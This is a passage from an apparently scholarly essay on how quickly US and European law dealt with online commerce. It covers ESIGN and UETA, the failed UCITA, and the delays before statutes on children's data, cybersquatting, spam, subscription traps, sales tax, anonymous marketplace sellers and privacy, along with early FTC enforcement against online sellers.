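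The Senate passed a bill for the *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act* on 19 November 1999, and the House passed its own version on 16 February 2000. Negotiators from both chambers reported an agreed text on 8 June (U.S. Congress, 2000). The House approved it on 14 June by 426 votes to 4 (Congressional Record, 2000), and the Senate approved it on 16 June by 87 to 0 (U.S. Senate, *Roll Call Vote 106th Congress*, 2000). President Clinton signed it on 30 June, eleven months after UETA was approved in Denver, and most of it took effect on 1 October (U.S. Congress, 2000).

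### How ESIGN and state law fit together

ESIGN's basic rule is the principle of non-discrimination. It applies to signatures, contracts and other records in any transaction that affects interstate or foreign commerce, which includes practically every online shop's sales. Congress left other legal duties unchanged, so a seller who had to give a buyer certain information before a sale still had to give the same information at the same time.

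Congress also left much of UETA out of ESIGN, which has no rules on when a message counts as received, on mistakes in electronic contracts, or on attribution (whose act an electronic signature counts as). Wittie and Winn saw these gaps as a reason for states to keep adopting UETA.

A federal statute ordinarily prevails over a conflicting state one, but ESIGN lets a state replace the basic federal rules with its own in either of two ways. The state can enact the official text of UETA, or it can enact another law that is consistent with ESIGN and does not favour a specific technology, which rules out a statute like Utah's. If the state passes this second kind of law after ESIGN, the law must also refer to ESIGN by name.

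This put a federal rule in place everywhere at once and let each state replace it with the uniform act when it was ready. States that amended UETA were in a less certain position. Slides by the law firm Goodwin Procter, in an Alaska legislative file, set out four possible readings of the provision. Under the strictest reading, a state that departed from the official text in any way would lose its entire exemption.

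In 2001 Towle advised states to repeal the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), now that there was a federal law, but no movement to repeal it followed.

### What the consumer groups won

Consumer advocates objected to UETA from the start. Consumers Union, the publisher of *Consumer Reports*, asked in an August 1999 memo whether the act was a "Consumer Nightmare or Opportunity?" and proposed amendments the following month. A paper notice arrives in the mail whether or not the recipient owns a computer, but an electronic one may go to an address she no longer uses or come in a format she cannot open. UETA lets a business send the electronic notice if her conduct suggests that she agreed to deal electronically.

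Their main gain in Congress was ESIGN's consumer consent rule, which has no counterpart in UETA. Before a business replaces a legally required written notice with an electronic one, it must tell the consumer about her right to paper, her right to withdraw consent, and the hardware and software she will need. She must then consent, or confirm her consent, electronically in a way that reasonably demonstrates she can open the notices. Wittie and Winn give the example of a consumer who ticks an "I consent" box inside a Word 2000 document, which shows that she can open such documents.

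The rule applies only where another law already entitles the consumer to information in writing, as federal law does for the cost of a loan. An ordinary online purchase requires no such written notice, so a shop selling CDs could ignore the rule. The mutual fund industry, which Wittie had represented on the bill, also got an exception. Congress gave the Securities and Exchange Commission thirty days to exempt fund prospectuses, and the agency met the deadline.

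ESIGN also leaves paper requirements in place for certain important household notices, including those about utility shutoffs, home foreclosures, health insurance cancellations and recalls of dangerous products. Clinton used these protections to present the bill as a consumer measure, claiming in his *Statement on House of Representatives Action on Electronic Signatures Legislation* that it would ensure that "our consumer protections apply" online.

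It is less clear whether states can remove the consent rule. The rule is in the section of ESIGN that a state may replace by enacting UETA, so on a literal reading a state could remove it by adopting UETA's official text. In practice lawyers have been cautious, and Westlaw Today was still advising businesses in 2021 that the rule applied in most states.

### From eighteen states to forty-nine

Adoption of UETA sped up after ESIGN. Twenty-three states had enacted it by December 2000 and forty by September 2002, just over three years after the Denver meeting. Adoption then slowed sharply. *A Primer on Electronic Contracting and Transactions in North Carolina* (Lord, 2007) lists Georgia, Illinois, New York and Washington as the four states still without it. The number of enacting states did not reach forty-nine until 2021, by which time Illinois and Washington had joined.

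Electronic contracts were not in doubt in the holdout states. ESIGN applied there, Illinois and Washington also had earlier electronic signature laws of their own, and New York still relies on its Electronic Signatures and Records Act. The last nine states took nineteen years mainly because they had little reason to hurry.

### The European directives

The European Union had adopted much the same rules by the same summer. In December 1999 it adopted a directive on electronic signatures, which barred member states from denying a signature legal effect solely because it was electronic. The directive on electronic commerce, adopted on 8 June 2000, the same day American negotiators reported the final text of ESIGN, required member states to ensure that people could form contracts electronically.

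Unlike ESIGN, the signatures directive had two levels. Besides the general rule, it gave a signature the same standing as a handwritten one if the signer used a secure device and a certificate that met detailed conditions. The upper level resembled Utah's scheme, but under the directive simpler signatures kept their legal effect. A legislature can therefore encourage one technology without shutting out the rest. The EU replaced the directive with a regulation in 2014.

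Member states had to carry out the directives, so Europe avoided a twenty-year wait for the last adopter. But Europe was no quicker at the start, because the directives came about ten years after a study for the European Commission had catalogued every member state's paper and signature rules by 1990. The United States and Europe finished within weeks of each other, which suggests that the American timing owed less to Congress in particular than to pressures they shared, chiefly the growth of the web and the example of the Model Law.

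### Why it went quickly

The United States took less than four years to adopt a national rule, counting from the August 1996 decision to draft UETA. Four circumstances helped it move that quickly.

Organised demand helped these laws pass. The technology and financial industries knew what they wanted, and when the state process disappointed them, they had the means to go to Congress. The laws also cost government little. UETA and ESIGN needed no new agency, license or inspector, whereas Utah had set up a licensing system and for a time required one of its own offices to issue certificates. Few people stood to lose, as the votes in June 2000 show, and consumer groups had specific complaints that Congress could meet with a consent rule and a list of exceptions. Finally, Congress had existing text to work from. UETA drew on UNCITRAL's text, and ESIGN took much from UETA, so Congress did not have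 to define an electronic record from scratch.

Because all four were present together, it is hard to tell from ESIGN alone how much each one mattered. The Uniform Law Commission happened to create something close to an experiment when, at the same annual meeting in July 1999, it approved a second act, the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA), on contracts for software and other digital information. In Lord's view, UCITA had an even more distinguished pedigree than UETA, because it began as a joint project with the American Law Institute, a body of eminent judges, professors and practitioners, to extend the Uniform Commercial Code. The software industry wanted it, the text was ready, and it would have cost state governments little, but only Virginia and Maryland enacted it.

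UETA left contract terms to the parties and existing law, while UCITA governed the terms themselves. UCITA would, for example, have made it easier for sellers to enforce license terms that customers saw only after paying. Consumer advocates, libraries and large corporate buyers of software fought it state by state. Iowa, North Carolina and West Virginia passed laws to protect their residents from it, and in 2003 the commission stopped promoting it.

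The two acts differed in other ways. UCITA was much longer, and the American Law Institute had pulled out of the joint project before the commission approved it, which probably did not reassure state legislators. Both differences arose partly because UCITA set the terms between buyers and sellers, which requires more rules and gives people more to disagree about. The comparison suggests that industry demand and a finished draft produce law quickly only when nobody with influence expects to lose by it. UCITA was enabling law too, at least from the software sellers' point of view. A statute that decided who pays when an AI agent buys the wrong thing would face the same difficulty, because the customer, the shop or the agent's maker would have to bear the loss.

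## Laws against the harms of online commerce

Congress passed a law on children's data twenty months before ESIGN and a law on domain names seven months before it. Both did much better than one would expect, since protective laws nearly always cost somebody money and so should fare more like UCITA than like UETA. Laws against other harms came between nine and twenty-eight years after the Sting CD sale, and Congress still has not passed a general privacy law.

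The table gives two figures for each lag, one measured from August 1994 and one from the first dated sign of the harm. The two figures are the same for sales tax because the loss began with the first untaxed sale.

| Harm | Starting point | Response | Lag from starting point | Lag from August 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting children's data | Consumer group's report, March 1996 | COPPA, October 1998 | 2 years 7 months | 4 years 2 months |
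| Domain names that exploit trademarks | *Wired* article, October 1994 | Anticybersquatting Act, November 1999 | 5 years 1 month | 5 years 3 months |
| Spam | "Green card" advertisement, April 1994 | CAN-SPAM, December 2003 | 9 years 8 months | 9 years 4 months |
| Subscription charges without clear consent | First online enrolments, 1999 | ROSCA, December 2010 | about 11 years | 16 years 4 months |
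| Uncollected sales tax | First encrypted web sale, August 1994 | *Wayfair* decision, June 2018 | 23 years 10 months | 23 years 10 months |
| Anonymous marketplace sellers | Tiffany's suit against eBay, 2004 | INFORM Consumers Act, December 2022 | about 18 years | 28 years 4 months |
| Misuse of adults' personal data | FTC asks for a statute, May 2000 | None | more than 26 years so far | more than 32 years so far |

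### Children's data

In the mid-1990s some children's websites offered games and prizes to children who filled in a form with their name, address and tastes. Hardly anyone lost money this way, but strangers learned where children lived and advertisers could write to them directly. Nobody has convincingly estimated that harm in money, so the best measure is how common the practice was. In 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) examined 212 children's sites and found that 89% collected personal information, 23% told children to ask a parent first, and fewer than 10% gave parents any control over what happened to the information.

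The Center for Media Education, a small consumer group in Washington, had warned about online marketing to children in a March 1996 report, *Web of Deception*. It then complained to the FTC about KidsCom, a site where children answered surveys to earn points towards prizes. In July 1997, FTC staff concluded that KidsCom had probably broken the general ban on deceptive practices, but they took no action because the site had already changed its practices.

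In June 1998 the FTC asked Congress for a law, and in October President Clinton signed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) as part of a large spending bill. The act requires a site's operator to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting a child's information if the site is aimed at children under 13 or the operator knows the user is under 13. Parents can see the information collected and have it deleted.

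Sites kept collecting children's data in other ways. Many banned children under 13, but children could get in by giving a false date of birth. Google paid $170 million in 2019 to settle charges that YouTube had tracked children for advertising, and the games company Epic paid $275 million in 2022 in another children's privacy case.

COPPA's detailed requirements are in an FTC rule, which the agency can update. It did so in 2013. Alston & Bird's *FTC Publishes Amendments to COPPA Rule* (2025) dates the start of the next review to 2019. The FTC approved the amended rule on 16 January 2025, four days before a change of president. The new administration froze unpublished rules, according to Keller and Heckman (2025), so the agency had to approve the text again, with minor changes. It published the rule in April 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of it. Jones Day's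 *FTC Finalizes Amendments to the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act Rule* (2025) lists separate parental consent for targeted advertising among the main changes. The update took about six years from the start of the review to publication, more than twice as long as the original statute took from the first warning.

Teenagers have no equivalent federal law. The House passed a children's online safety bill in June 2026, but according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026), a competing Senate measure was an obstacle. A Senate committee advanced its own version in August, Campbell reports in *Senate advances the latest Kids Online Safety Act out of committee* (2026).

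### Domain names and trademarks

In the early 1990s anyone could register an unclaimed .com address, and the company that ran the registry did not check who owned the trademark. The journalist Joshua Quittner registered mcdonalds.com and asked readers of *Wired* in October 1994 what he should do with it. McDonald's eventually got the name by paying $3,500 towards internet equipment for a New York school.

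Other people registered domain names to make money for themselves. Dennis Toeppen, of Illinois, registered more than a hundred, including the names of several airlines, and asked the camera maker Panavision for $13,000 to give up panavision.com. Such sums were trivial to large companies, and legal fees and lost customers probably cost them more, but Congress had no reliable total for either when it legislated.

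Courts stretched existing trademark law to cover Toeppen, who lost to Panavision in a federal appeals court in 1998. Trademark owners had more trouble with registrants who hid their identities. Porsche sued 128 domain names instead of their registrants, but a federal judge in Virginia dismissed the suit in 1999 because the statute Porsche relied on allowed suits only against people.

Two remedies arrived within a few months of each other. ICANN, the private non-profit that had recently taken over management of the domain name system, adopted a dispute procedure in August 1999. Everyone who registers a .com name agrees to it by contract. To win, a trademark owner must show that the name is confusingly similar to the mark, and that its holder has no legitimate interest in it and registered and used it in bad faith. A panel decides from written submissions, usually within a few months, and can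 only cancel or transfer the name.

Clinton signed the Anticybersquatting Consumer Protection Act on 29 November 1999, again as part of a spending bill. It lets a trademark owner claim between $1,000 and $100,000 in damages for each domain name. If the holder cannot be found or is outside the jurisdiction of US courts, the owner can sue the domain name itself, as Porsche had tried to do.

Cybersquatting didn't stop. The World Intellectual Property Organization, the largest body that hears these disputes, received 1,857 complaints in 2000 and has recently received more than 6,000 a year. But a trademark owner can now recover a name for a fee of about $1,500 plus the cost of a lawyer, and rarely needs to sue under the statute. Domain names are the only one of the six cases in which private rules came first and still resolve most disputes.

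### Spam

Bulk advertising by computer began before web shops did. On 12 April 1994 two Arizona lawyers, Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, posted advertisements for their help with the US green card lottery to thousands of discussion groups on Usenet, a network older than the web. Readers were furious, and the episode made "spam" a familiar word.

Spam was a nuisance for some years before it became a serious cost. According to the findings in Congress's 2003 statute, unsolicited commercial messages grew from 7% of e-mail in 2001 to more than half by 2003. Ferris Research, a consultancy, estimated that spam cost American organisations about $10 billion in 2003, though this figure is rough because most of the cost was employees' time, which is hard to value. Congress passed the statute almost ten years after the Canter and Siegel advertisement, but only two or three years after spam became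 a large share of e-mail.

Nevada passed the first state law against spam in 1997, and more than thirty states had one by 2003. California probably prompted Congress to act. In September 2003 it passed a law, due to take effect on 1 January 2004, that banned commercial e-mail to anyone who had not asked for it and let recipients sue for $1,000 a message. President George W. Bush signed the CAN-SPAM Act on 16 December 2003. It took effect on the same day California's law was due to, and displaced most of that law. Marketers, like the technology companies that had asked for ESIGN four years earlier, preferred a single federal rule to a strict rule in the largest state.

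CAN-SPAM allows a company to send commercial e-mail without permission until the recipient objects. The sender must not disguise where the message came from or use a misleading subject line, and must include a postal address and a working way to opt out. The FTC, state attorneys general and internet providers can sue, but ordinary recipients cannot.

Honest companies added unsubscribe links, but others kept sending spam. In 2010, the security company MessageLabs estimated that spam made up nearly nine-tenths of all e-mail. In 2012, the economists Justin Rao and David Reiley estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised earned about $200 million worldwide. Most people see little spam today because e-mail providers filter it out.

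A stricter statute might not have helped much. A July 2002 European Union directive had required prior consent for marketing email, and Europeans still received plenty of spam. A sender on another continent who forges the return address is about as hard to sue under either rule.

### Charges passed on without clear consent

The case with the best evidence concerns discount clubs run by three Connecticut companies, Affinion, Vertrue and Webloyalty, which recruited members at the checkouts of other companies' websites. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Aggressive Sales Tactics on the Internet and Their Impact on American Consumers* (2009) describes the method. Someone buying cinema tickets typed in a card number and submitted the order. Before the confirmation appeared, another page, usually carrying the ticket site's name, offered $10 cash back, with a large "Yes" button and a much less visible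 link to decline. A customer who clicked "Yes" and entered an e-mail address had joined a club. The ticket site then passed the card number to the club's owner, a practice known as data pass. After a free month, the club charged $10 to $20 a month until the customer noticed.

Chris Steffen of Los Angeles, one of those customers, bought tickets through Movietickets.com and found months later that a club called Reservation Rewards had been charging him $10 a month. He thought he was partly to blame, but pointed out that people in a hurry to book a film do not read the small print.

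Between 1999 and 2009 the companies signed up online shoppers more than 35 million times. The clubs brought in over $1.4 billion, of which $792 million went to the more than 450 shops that supplied the customers. Classmates.com alone made over $70 million. Not all of the $1.4 billion came from people who had been tricked, but the committee's evidence suggests that very few members used the discounts. A Webloyalty employee wrote that "at least 90% of our members don't know anything about the membership", and someone at Vertrue estimated that about 98% of its calls were from people cancelling.

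Regulators knew about the technique well before they dealt with it online, because the same companies had used it by telephone and post. Minnesota sued Vertrue's predecessor in 1999, and in 2000 the state attorneys general warned the FTC about sellers who already held a customer's card number. The FTC agreed that people think they consent when they give their card number, and in 2003 it regulated the practice in telephone sales. It did not extend that rule to websites, so the method remained in use there for about seven more years.

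State lawsuits had little effect in the meantime. The settlements the committee lists for Affinion and Vertrue come to about $43 million at most, or 3% of what the clubs took online, and some of the settlement money was for sales by post or telephone. Iowa sued Vertrue in 2006 and did not win a ruling until March 2010.

Senator Jay Rockefeller, chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, opened his inquiry in May 2009. The three companies first offered to ask customers for the last four digits of their card. Florencia Marotta-Wurgler, a law professor who had signed up to test this, told the committee that she took it for an identity check, not a payment. In December the committee wrote to Visa, MasterCard and American Express, and within weeks the three companies agreed to ask for all sixteen digits. The committee's *Supplemental Report on Aggressive Sales Tactics on the Internet* (2010) found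 that data pass already broke the card companies' own rules, and that the card companies had handled 1.4 million disputed charges and more than 10 million refunds for the three companies between 2006 and 2008.

The supplemental report explains why refunds had not ended the practice. The companies trained their staff to cancel a membership quickly so that the customer would not think to ask for money back. Customers got a full refund if they used what the committee called the "magic words" by mentioning an attorney general, their bank or the Better Business Bureau. Some customers belonged to several clubs without knowing it, and Webloyalty and Vertrue instructed their staff not to tell them.

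Rockefeller introduced his bill as the second report came out, and President Barack Obama signed it in December 2010 as the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA). The act bans data pass and requires a club that sells at another shop's checkout to get the full card number from the customer. ROSCA came about eleven years after the first online enrolments but only nineteen months after Rockefeller opened his inquiry, so most of the delay came before Congress took an interest.

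### From discount clubs to Prime

Data pass ended, but complaints about ordinary subscriptions, which ROSCA also covers, have grown. The FTC's *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026) reports that complaints about recurring charges rose from at least 33 a day in late 2020 to more than 90 a day in 2025. Some of the rise may be because people now have more subscriptions. Still, the FTC had concluded in 2014 that ROSCA and its own telephone rule might be enough, and it no longer thinks so.

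The FTC's main rule on subscriptions dates from 1973 and covers only plans like the old book and record clubs. In 2024 about 25 sellers were subject to it. The agency began to revise the rule in 2019 and received over 16,000 comments on its proposal. In October 2024 it adopted the revision known as the "click to cancel" rule, which required cancelling to be at least as easy as signing up.

Trade associations for cable, home security and online advertising companies challenged the FTC's click-to-cancel rule in court within days. A federal appeals court struck it down on 8 July 2025, six days before companies had to comply. According to Rijo's *Explaining negative option billing* (2026), the court did so because the FTC had skipped a preliminary analysis that it must carry out when a rule's economic effect exceeds $100 million. The judges wrote that they "certainly do not endorse the use of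 unfair and deceptive practices", according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC’s Click-to-Cancel Rule Vacated by Federal Appeals Court* (2025), but they thought the procedural mistake invalidated the rule.

The FTC started again on 13 March 2026 by asking, in a notice, whether it needs a new rule. The previous attempt took five years from the same stage to a final rule, and at that pace a new rule would come in 2031. ROSCA, the 1973 rule and state renewal laws all remain in force, according to Mayer Brown's *Click-to-Cancelled! Eighth Circuit Vacates Federal Trade Commission’s Revised Negative Option Rule* (2025). New York City has also added its own click-to-cancel rules, as Bode reported in *click to cancel* in July 2026.

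ROSCA proved stronger than its first decade suggested. In June 2023 the FTC sued Amazon, alleging that it had tricked people into joining Prime and made it hard to leave. On 17 September 2025 the judge ruled that Amazon had broken ROSCA by taking billing details before it disclosed the terms. Eight days later Amazon settled for $2.5 billion, of which $1 billion was a civil penalty and the rest was for refunds (Ho, 2025, *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations*). The penalty alone was more than two-thirds of what the discount clubs and their partners had made online in ten years.

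But Amazon's was only the third civil penalty the FTC had obtained under ROSCA in nearly fifteen years, according to TV Technology's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion to Settle FTC Case*. Consumer groups had objected to Prime's cancellation process more than four years earlier, according to EPIC's *FTC Settles With Amazon Over Manipulative Subscription Practices* (2025). The FTC has brought more cases since. In January 2026 it accused the question-and-answer site JustAnswer of advertising access for $1 to $5 and then charging up to $125 a month, and in October it and two states sued a contact lens retailer, according to the law firm Wiley's *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (October 13, 2026)*.

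### Uncollected sales tax

When Phil Brandenberger bought his CD from a seller in New Hampshire, a shop with no premises or staff in Pennsylvania did not have to collect that state's sales tax. In *Quill v. North Dakota*, a 1992 case about a mail-order seller of office supplies, the Supreme Court had ruled that a state could make a company collect its tax only if the company was physically present there. Buyers were supposed to pay an equivalent tax themselves, but almost none did.

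States knew they were losing sales tax on mail-order purchases long before the web increased the loss. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated in 2000 that internet sales were costing states and cities between $300 million and $3.8 billion that year. In November 2017 it calculated that they could gain $8 billion to $13 billion a year, or 2% to 4% of their general sales tax revenue, if they could make all distant sellers collect the tax. Local shops lost too, because online rivals could undercut them by the amount of the tax. This harm differs from the others because buyers kept the money they would have paid in tax.

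The justices had said in *Quill* that Congress was free to change the rule. A federal commission on taxing online commerce reported in 2000 without enough agreement to make a formal recommendation. In 2013 the Senate voted 69 to 27 for a bill that would have let states require collection, but the House never voted on it. In 2016 South Dakota passed a statute that contradicted *Quill*, to give the Supreme Court a chance to reconsider the ruling. On 21 June 2018, in *South Dakota v. Wayfair*, the court overruled *Quill* by five votes to four.

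By then the problem had shrunk. Amazon had built warehouses in so many states that by 2017 it was collecting tax in every state with a general sales tax, and the GAO estimated that states were already collecting 75% to 80% of the tax on distant sales. Chief Justice John Roberts, who dissented, cited the shrinking problem as a reason to leave the matter to Congress.

After waiting nearly twenty-four years, the states moved quickly. In January 2023, Missouri became the last state with a general sales tax to require distant sellers to collect it. Most states also made marketplaces collect the tax for their sellers. Roberts had worried about small businesses having to deal with more than 10,000 local tax jurisdictions. Those sellers now bear a cost that *Quill* had spared them, though South Dakota exempted any with less than $100,000 of sales and fewer than 200 transactions in the state.

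### Anonymous marketplace sellers

Shoppers on eBay or Amazon may buy from a stranger who uses a trading name. This makes it easier to sell counterfeits and goods stolen in bulk from shops. In a test published in 2018, the GAO bought 47 items from outside sellers on five popular shopping sites, and 20 were counterfeit. It chose products that counterfeiters are known to copy, so the result doesn't show how common counterfeits are among online goods in general.

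Estimates for stolen goods are weaker still, because they come largely from retailers who wanted a law. The Retail Industry Leaders Association, which represents large chains, put theft from shops at up to $68.9 billion in 2019. An unknown share of this was organised, and only some of the goods stolen that way ended up for sale online. Another trade group, the National Retail Federation, said organised crime accounted for nearly half of the industry's $94.5 billion of missing stock, but withdrew the claim in December 2023, a year after the statute passed.

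In 2004 the jeweller Tiffany sued eBay over counterfeits, after buying supposed Tiffany items on the site and judging about three-quarters of them to be fake. In 2010 an appeals court ruled for eBay, which settled the law in marketplaces' favour. The court held that a marketplace must act on particular listings it knows to be counterfeit, but that a general awareness of the problem creates no duty to look for them.

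Large retailers took up the cause around 2020 and pressed for state and federal laws. Marketplaces opposed the early bills, then supported a less strict federal one. President Joe Biden signed the INFORM Consumers Act in December 2022, again as part of a spending bill, and it took effect in June 2023. Marketplaces must collect and verify the bank details, tax number and contact information of anyone who makes at least 200 sales of new goods, totaling at least $5,000, in a year. They must also show buyers the name and contact details of sellers who take in $20,000 or more a year.

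The FTC brought its first case under the act in September 2025, against the shopping site Temu, which agreed to pay $2 million. Nobody has shown whether the act has reduced the amount of stolen or counterfeit merchandise for sale online. It makes anonymous selling harder, but a thief can still move to a platform that does not process payments.

### The missing privacy law

The United States has no general federal statute on what companies may do with personal data. In 1998, the FTC asked Congress to protect children's data online but preferred to let industry regulate itself for adults. In May 2000, it asked Congress for a law covering adults too, after a survey found that only 20% of sampled websites followed, even in part, all four practices it considered basic: notice, choice, access and security. Its next chairman withdrew the request in 2001 and promised more enforcement of existing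 law instead.

Quinlan (2026), in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, counts three major federal privacy proposals in recent years. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act came close in 2022 but never reached a full House vote, and the American Privacy Rights Act failed in 2024. Representative Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, introduced the SECURE Data Act in April 2026. An expert at IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, told Quinlan that the chance of passing a law in 2026 was "vanishingly small".

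All three proposals would have overridden state privacy laws to some degree. Twenty-two states had passed such laws by June 2026, according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026). Businesses want one national rule to replace them. Lawmakers from California, among others, do not want a weaker federal law to replace their state's stronger one. Each new state law gives companies another reason to seek a federal statute, but it also gives another congressional delegation a state law to defend.

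Businesses responded to California's spam law with the same demand, and Congress met it in under three months. Acting was easier in 2003 because California's law had not yet taken effect and nobody was used to relying on it. By the time Congress began serious work on privacy, Californians had held privacy rights for years.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026) reports that House negotiators agreed to include privacy and data broker provisions in the children's bill. Some of the measures that failed to become law through the adult bills may now do so through this one.

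### Mail-order rules in Europe

The European Union took a different route, starting work on the rules that would protect online buyers when there were hardly any online shops. The European Commission proposed rules on distance selling in 1992 with catalogues, telephone sales and television shopping in mind. The resulting directive, adopted in May 1997, covered any contract that a business and a consumer made without meeting in person. Its list of examples included e-mail, and web shops fitted the definition without amendment.

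The seller had to identify itself and state the full price and delivery cost before the sale, then confirm these details in writing or another lasting form. The buyer could cancel within seven working days without giving a reason, or within three months if the seller had not sent the confirmation. A business could not treat silence as agreement to pay for unordered goods. Member states had until June 2000 to pass their own laws, so many European shoppers had these rights within about six years of the first encrypted web sale.

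The discount clubs would have violated some parts of the directive, since a page carrying a cinema site's name hid the identity of the seller. But the directive's cancellation right lasted only seven working days, so it would have expired well before a thirty-day free trial ended, and a customer who did not know about the membership had no reason to cancel it.

The Consumer Rights Directive of 2011, which applied from June 2014, lengthened the cancellation period to fourteen days and banned pre-ticked boxes for extra purchases. It also requires order buttons to say that clicking them creates an obligation to pay, and customers are not bound by a contract if the button doesn't say so. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a customer who takes a free trial has one right to cancel, at the start of the trial. If the seller failed to explain clearly that the trial would become a paid subscription,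 the customer gets another when payment begins. Since 19 June 2026 web shops have also had to provide a cancellation button.

Europe had subscription traps too, but it dealt with the best-known one sooner. After complaints by consumer groups, Amazon agreed with the European Commission in July 2022 to let Prime members in the EU cancel in two clicks. American members had to wait for the settlement of September 2025.

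Much of Europe's advantage came from defining the problem broadly. Its rule about selling at a distance covered websites as soon as they existed, whereas the FTC's 1973 rule covered one type of subscription plan and its 2003 rule covered one medium. But since before online selling was common, honest European shops have had to accept returns from buyers who merely changed their minds, and they presumably pass the cost on in their prices.

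### Who gained from the delay

The FTC's two decisions of 1998 come close to a controlled comparison. In a single report on websites' collection of personal data, the agency asked for a statute to protect children but not one for adults. Congress passed the children's law within four months. Sympathy for children is part of the explanation, and no company wanted to publicly defend collecting addresses from eight-year-olds. Cost probably mattered more, because few sites were aimed at children, while adults' data was becoming the basis of online advertising.

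Trademark owners had a different advantage, in that they were large companies that could each see their own loss and pay a lawyer, while their opponents were individuals like Toeppen with no trade association. By contrast, discount club members each lost perhaps a hundred dollars, many never noticed, and nobody knew the total until a Senate committee demanded the clubs' records. The clubs also shared more than half of the proceeds with hundreds of well-known shops, which might otherwise have complained about them.

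Organised victims do not always get a quick response. State governments were well organised and had official estimates of their losses, but they waited nearly twenty-four years for *Wayfair*. Distant sellers and customers who did not pay the tax gained from the delay, and a member of Congress who voted to end it could expect an opponent to call the vote a tax increase. In each of the slow cases, an organised group benefited from delay. The marketplace case also fits this pattern. Buyers of counterfeits had complained since at least the time of Tiffany's suit, but Congress acted only after national chains decided that online thieves were costing them money, and it then took about two years.

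Opposition was not the only cause of the delay. Spam became a large problem only after 2001, and three of the five statutes passed inside year-end spending bills, so the budget calendar partly determined their exact dates. Ignorance of the harms explains less of the delay than Collingridge's dilemma would suggest. In 2003 the FTC understood the problem with passing on card numbers and had written a rule against it, and the online version of the practice differed only in taking place on a screen.

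Passing a law often did not end the harm. Spam, subscription traps and the collection of children's data continued, in part because the laws had to be enforced against thousands of separate websites and senders, some of them abroad. The harms that fell most sharply were those that a few companies could stop. Registrars transfer a disputed domain name when a panel orders it, and marketplaces collect sales tax for the sellers who use them. Data pass continued through a decade of state lawsuits but ended within weeks of a letter to three card companies.

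## What governed online sales before the new statutes

On 12 September 1994, a month after Phil Brandenberger bought his Sting CD, the Federal Trade Commission sued an online seller for the first time. Brian Corzine had advertised a $99 kit on America Online, then one of the main ways Americans went online, claiming it would let buyers legally open a new credit file. According to the FTC's *Commission Enforcement Actions Involving the Internet and Online Services* (2003), a court froze his assets. By 21 November he had settled, agreeing to stop making the claims and to pay $1,917 in refunds.

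The FTC could act against deceptive online sales without a new statute, because the Federal Trade Commission Act has banned deceptive business practices of every kind since 1938. Online buyers could also rely on other old laws and on protections added by judges, card networks and websites. How much these helped depended largely on how the buyer paid.

### The general ban on deception

Corzine's was the FTC's only internet case until the agency brought nine more in March 1996, according to the Los Angeles Times' *O.C. Company 1 of 9 Charged With Net Fraud*. The FTC brought its hundredth in September 1999, according to its *Protecting Consumers Online* (1999). By April 2001 it had brought 170, and courts had ordered more than $180 million in refunds or surrendered profits, according to the *Prepared Statement of the Federal Trade Commission on "Internet Fraud"* (2001). More than half of the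 cases involved frauds older than the web, such as pyramid schemes and false promises of income from working at home, so a law that named no technology applied to them easily.

The ban also covered tricks that had not been possible before. In 1997 the FTC sued the operators of pornography sites that offered a free viewing program. Once installed, the program silently cut the visitor's connection and dialled a number abroad, and the visitor later got a telephone bill for calls to Moldova at more than $2 a minute. Within eight days of the suit the defendants had put $1 million aside for refunds. In this and a related case, the FTC eventually recovered the full $2.1 million that more than 25,000 people had lost.

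Recovery was harder when the money had left the country. The Fortuna Alliance, a pyramid scheme run through a website, promised $5,000 a month for each $250 invested and took in more than $11 million. Its operators moved about half of that to offshore accounts, mostly in Antigua. The FTC sued in May 1996 but had to go back to court twice to make the operators comply. By mid-1998, roughly 15,600 people had received a total of about $5.5 million.

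The general ban was also weak at home, because the FTC could ask for refunds but usually could not fine a company for a first offence. In 1997 the FTC accused America Online and its rivals CompuServe and Prodigy of offering free trials without making clear that customers had to cancel to avoid monthly charges. All three agreed to explain their terms properly. Other sellers had little to fear from offering such trials until ROSCA added fines in 2010.

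In 2021 the FTC also lost its main legal basis for refunds. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the section of the act the FTC had used for most of these orders lets courts stop a practice but not award money. The agency can still get refunds through a longer process, or when a seller breaks a specific rule or statute. Under the general ban alone, it has less power against a dishonest seller today than it had against Corzine.

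### Late deliveries

The FTC also had a specific rule about late deliveries. It began work on the rule in 1971, after complaints that mail-order companies were shipping goods late or not at all, and issued it in 1975. A seller must ship within the time it promised, or within thirty days if it gave no time. If it cannot, it must ask the buyer to accept a new date and must refund any buyer who does not agree.

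In 1993 the FTC extended its Mail Order Rule to telephone orders. The new wording covered orders that a computer sent over a telephone line, according to Arent Fox's *Mailin' It In*. Since nearly everyone who used the web at home in the 1990s dialled in, the rule covered web shops from the beginning. The FTC first enforced it online in March 1996, against a man who advertised memory chips in a discussion group and almost never sent any.

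Large online shops broke the FTC's Mail or Telephone Order Merchandise Rule at Christmas 1999. Many had promised delivery within days, but some ran out of stock or could not pack orders fast enough. In July 2000, the FTC (2000) announced settlements with seven of them, including Macys.com, Toysrus.com and the music shop CDnow, with penalties of up to $350,000 each and about $1.5 million in all. The agency waived all but $100,000 of CDnow's $300,000 penalty because the company was so short of money.

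The enforcement was quick, with seven months between the late parcels and the penalties, and the next season went better. E-Commerce Times quoted Jodie Bernstein, the FTC's head of consumer protection, as saying that people had reported fewer late deliveries in 2000 and that the season did not seem to need new investigations. But the agency was judging its own work, and shops that had disappointed customers at Christmas had a commercial reason to fix their warehouses anyway.

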